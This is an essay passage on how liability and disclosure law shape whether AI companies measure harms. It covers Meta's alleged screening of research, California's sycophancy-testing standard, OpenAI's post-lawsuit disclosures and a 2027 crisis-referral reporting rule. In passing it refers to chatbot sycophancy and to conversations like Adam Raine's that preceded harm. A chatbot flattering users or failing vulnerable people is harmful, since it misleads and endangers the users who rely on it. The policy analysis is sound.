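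In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that after internal research leaked in 2021, the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked studies of children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. If the employees are right, fear of disclosure can change what a company studies, although the leak and the political reaction to it may have mattered as much as any lawsuit.

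California courts judge a manufacturer by what experts in its field could have known, so a company that didn't run a cheap public test for sycophancy has a poor defence if it says it didn't know about the problem. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects thorough, documented testing to put companies in a better position, but this is advice to clients and doesn't show that juries will reward testing.

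OpenAI has published more about these harms since the Raines sued, including estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis, mania or emotional attachment. This suggests that lawsuits haven't stopped it from measuring them. But outsiders see only the results OpenAI chooses to release, and they don't know which studies it decided not to run.

Companies can benefit from not looking for harm, and lawmakers can reduce that advantage by requiring some measurements. From July 2027, California will require companion chatbot operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The count won't include what the chatbot said between referrals, so conversations like Adam Raine's would only add to the total.
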